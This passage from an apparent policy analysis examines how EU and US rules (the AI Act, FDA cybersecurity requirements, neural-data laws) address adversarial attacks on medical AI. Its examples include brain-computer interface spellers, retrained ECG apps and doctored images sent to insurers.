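The AI Act sets goals and leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been preparing a cybersecurity standard for AI to support Article 15. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method but must then show that it works. Slow progress on standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay.

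ETSI, another European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems as EN 304 223. Companies can use them now, but following them doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is not binding in either place. It helps makers and regulators use the same names for attacks. A company could base its threat model on the taxonomy's categories, but the taxonomy does not set a threshold that a device must meet for any of them.

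The FDA lists several security standards that may partly satisfy its testing recommendations, including IEC 81001-5-1 for health software. These standards cover the general security of software and its development. Following one is good evidence that a company looks for flaws in its code, but it does little to show that the company's diagnostic network can withstand PGD.

### Neural interfaces: private thoughts and altered commands

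Most recent law on neurotechnology deals with disclosure. A law can protect brain recordings from disclosure without doing anything to stop an attacker from changing what a device does. When Zhang and colleagues made a brain-computer interface speller type the wrong character, nobody had to read or share the user's data at that moment.

Colorado and California passed neural-data laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws treat neural data as sensitive and restrict how companies collect, use or share it. Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. Connecticut's wider privacy law also requires reasonable measures to protect the integrity of personal data. That might cover tampering with stored EEG, but it does not require a decoder to output the right command.

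UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It focuses on human rights such as mental privacy and freedom of thought, and doesn't bind governments or companies.

Privacy rules can still make some attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues needed earlier recordings from the user to compute a template, so keeping those recordings secret would deprive an attacker of the data for it. Bagley and colleagues argue that companies should limit how long they keep neural data, because future decoders will extract information that current ones can't. That limit would also leave fewer recordings to steal. It wouldn't prevent the attack that disrupted an SSVEP speller with a random sine wave, since that attack required no recordings.

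Device law comes closer to protecting commands. The FDA recommends that devices be able to prove where their data came from, and singles out the link between a doctor's programmer and an implanted neurostimulator. Bagley and colleagues suggest giving each unit its own digital credential during manufacture so that it can prove its identity to any system it connects to. Both measures can stop a stranger from impersonating the equipment, but they would not reveal a perturbation that entered at the electrode.

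The FDA also issued guidance in 2021 on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation. It covers laboratory tests, animal studies and clinical trial design. It doesn't cover the EEG caps used in the speller experiments, and it predates section 524B.

Many implanted interfaces are still in clinical trials, where the rules are looser. Section 524B covers applications to sell a device, not requests to test one on patients. For trials, the FDA recommends a shorter set of documents, including a list of software components and a consent form that mentions cybersecurity risks. It says a threat model and test reports "could be helpful", but doesn't specifically recommend them. A volunteer could therefore read about the risk of hacking in the consent form even though the FDA has seen no test of the decoder under attack.

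A headset sold for games or meditation may not be a medical device. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will cover many such products from December 11, 2027. It explicitly requires makers to protect data, commands and programs against changes that the user hasn't authorised. The Act excludes products that the medical device regulations cover, so a gaming headset will have a clearer rule on commands than a medical speller, though the device regulations may demand more of the speller in other ways.

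### An ECG app updated after clearance

Suppose a company sells an app that reads single-lead electrocardiograms from a watch and warns of atrial fibrillation. The FDA has cleared it through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on the market. A year later, the company retrains the app's neural network on more electrocardiograms.

The app is a medical device because it names a disease. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that, under a policy updated in January 2026, a wearable that only shows measurements such as heart rate variability may count as a wellness product if it presents them in terms of sleep, stress or exercise. The article also lists the conditions under which decision-support software falls outside device law, and software that analyses a medical image or signal doesn't meet them.

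A maker can release an update without a new application to the FDA if the update follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The plan describes future changes and how the maker will test them. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* reports that the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) describes a further edition from August 2025.

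The table shows what the company would send the FDA about cybersecurity for three kinds of update.

| Update | New application? | Cybersecurity documents |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that follows an authorised plan | No | None before release |
| Retraining outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes | A short set: changes to the security plan, any critical flaws and the list of software components |
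| A new wireless link or way of installing updates | Often | The full set |

The short set is available because the FDA classes a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for passwords and encryption but poor for adversarial examples. Retraining can make a network much easier to fool without changing either, as ordinary medical training did to the model Pramana and colleagues tested. An app could change in the same way and still qualify for the lighter review.

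The FDA keeps some discretion, because it intends to consider known security concerns for any type of change. A company could also include an attack test in its change control plan. For example, it could rerun the smooth attack of Han and colleagues on each new version and release that version only if the results are no worse than before. The cybersecurity guidance does not require such a test.

In the EU, the company would have to meet only the device regulations if it released the update before August 2, 2028. After that date, Article 15 would also apply if the app's design changed significantly. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant change. If it does, a maker could avoid Article 15's duty to address adversarial examples by keeping an old network, even if a newer one would be safer for patients.

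### When the hospital or insurer does the tampering

Security rules for devices mostly address attacks by outsiders, but the schemes that Finlayson and colleagues described involve people who have legitimate access to the images.

Section 524B binds the company that applies to sell a device. It places no duty on a hospital that buys the device or a doctor who perturbs a photograph before uploading it. The maker's security controls may not stop the doctor, because the doctor has a valid password and the file comes from the clinic. Fraud law applies to doctors who submit false claims. It may also apply to makers, since Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the FDA's cybersecurity requirements with enforcement under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

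An insurer's claims software usually falls outside section 524B. Federal law excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, including software that processes claims or determines eligibility for benefits. An insurer could therefore use a model to check dental X-rays when deciding whether to pay a claim without showing the FDA a threat model, even though a similar model that diagnosed the patient would need clearance.

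Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" and must follow the instructions for use. If it controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that deliberately perturbed its scans would have difficulty claiming that it had met this second duty, although the lawmakers probably had unsuitable data in mind, not sabotage. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but its separate sentence on adversarial examples has no such limit, so a provider should arguably prepare for dishonest customers too.

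Whether the Act treats an insurer's system as high-risk depends on who runs it and what it does. High-risk uses include decisions by public authorities on access to healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A private insurer's system for approving dental claims doesn't clearly fit either description. A dentist who sends the insurer a doctored X-ray isn't the deployer of that system, so the dentist's conduct would fall under ordinary fraud law.

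Some hospitals also build their own models. In the United States, a hospital that never applies to sell its model doesn't trigger section 524B. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He argues that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. To address adversarial attacks, such a framework would have to account for the hospital being the model's developer, its user and possibly the party that gains from a wrong answer.

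### Act now or wait

Finlayson and colleagues presented the timing of regulation as a dilemma in their 2019 *Science* paper. They described the procrastination principle, an idea from the early internet that engineers should not try to prevent every possible problem, because most will never arise and users can solve many of the rest later. In medicine, this would mean letting hospitals benefit from machine learning and dealing with adversarial attacks if they appear.

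Later evidence gives this view some support. The only attacks on record are researchers' experiments. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, a regulator that required it everywhere could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented. A fixed pass mark would also become less useful over time, because makers would train their models to resist the official test attack while attackers switched to others.

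Regulators have reason to act early because medical equipment is hard to change once hospitals have bought it. Mirsky and colleagues found scanners and archives too old to encrypt their traffic. The FDA warns that security problems are harder to fix after a device goes on sale, and wants makers to build security in from the start. Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that an insurer could later check for changes. This works only if cameras, scanners and insurers all support it, which takes years to arrange. If regulators wait for a proven fraud before requiring fingerprints, investigators will lack the original ones they need to examine it.

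The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some measures burden makers much more than others. Fingerprints and secure connections also protect against ordinary tampering, so they are worth having even if nobody ever computes an adversarial perturbation for profit. Requiring adversarial training is a greater burden because it can reduce a model's accuracy. A middle option is to require makers to test each model against a stated attack and publish the result, which wouldn't force them to give up any accuracy. Article 13 of the AI Act comes close to requiring this. The FDA could ask for the same in its final AI guidance, and could include retrained models that now qualify for the short set of documents.
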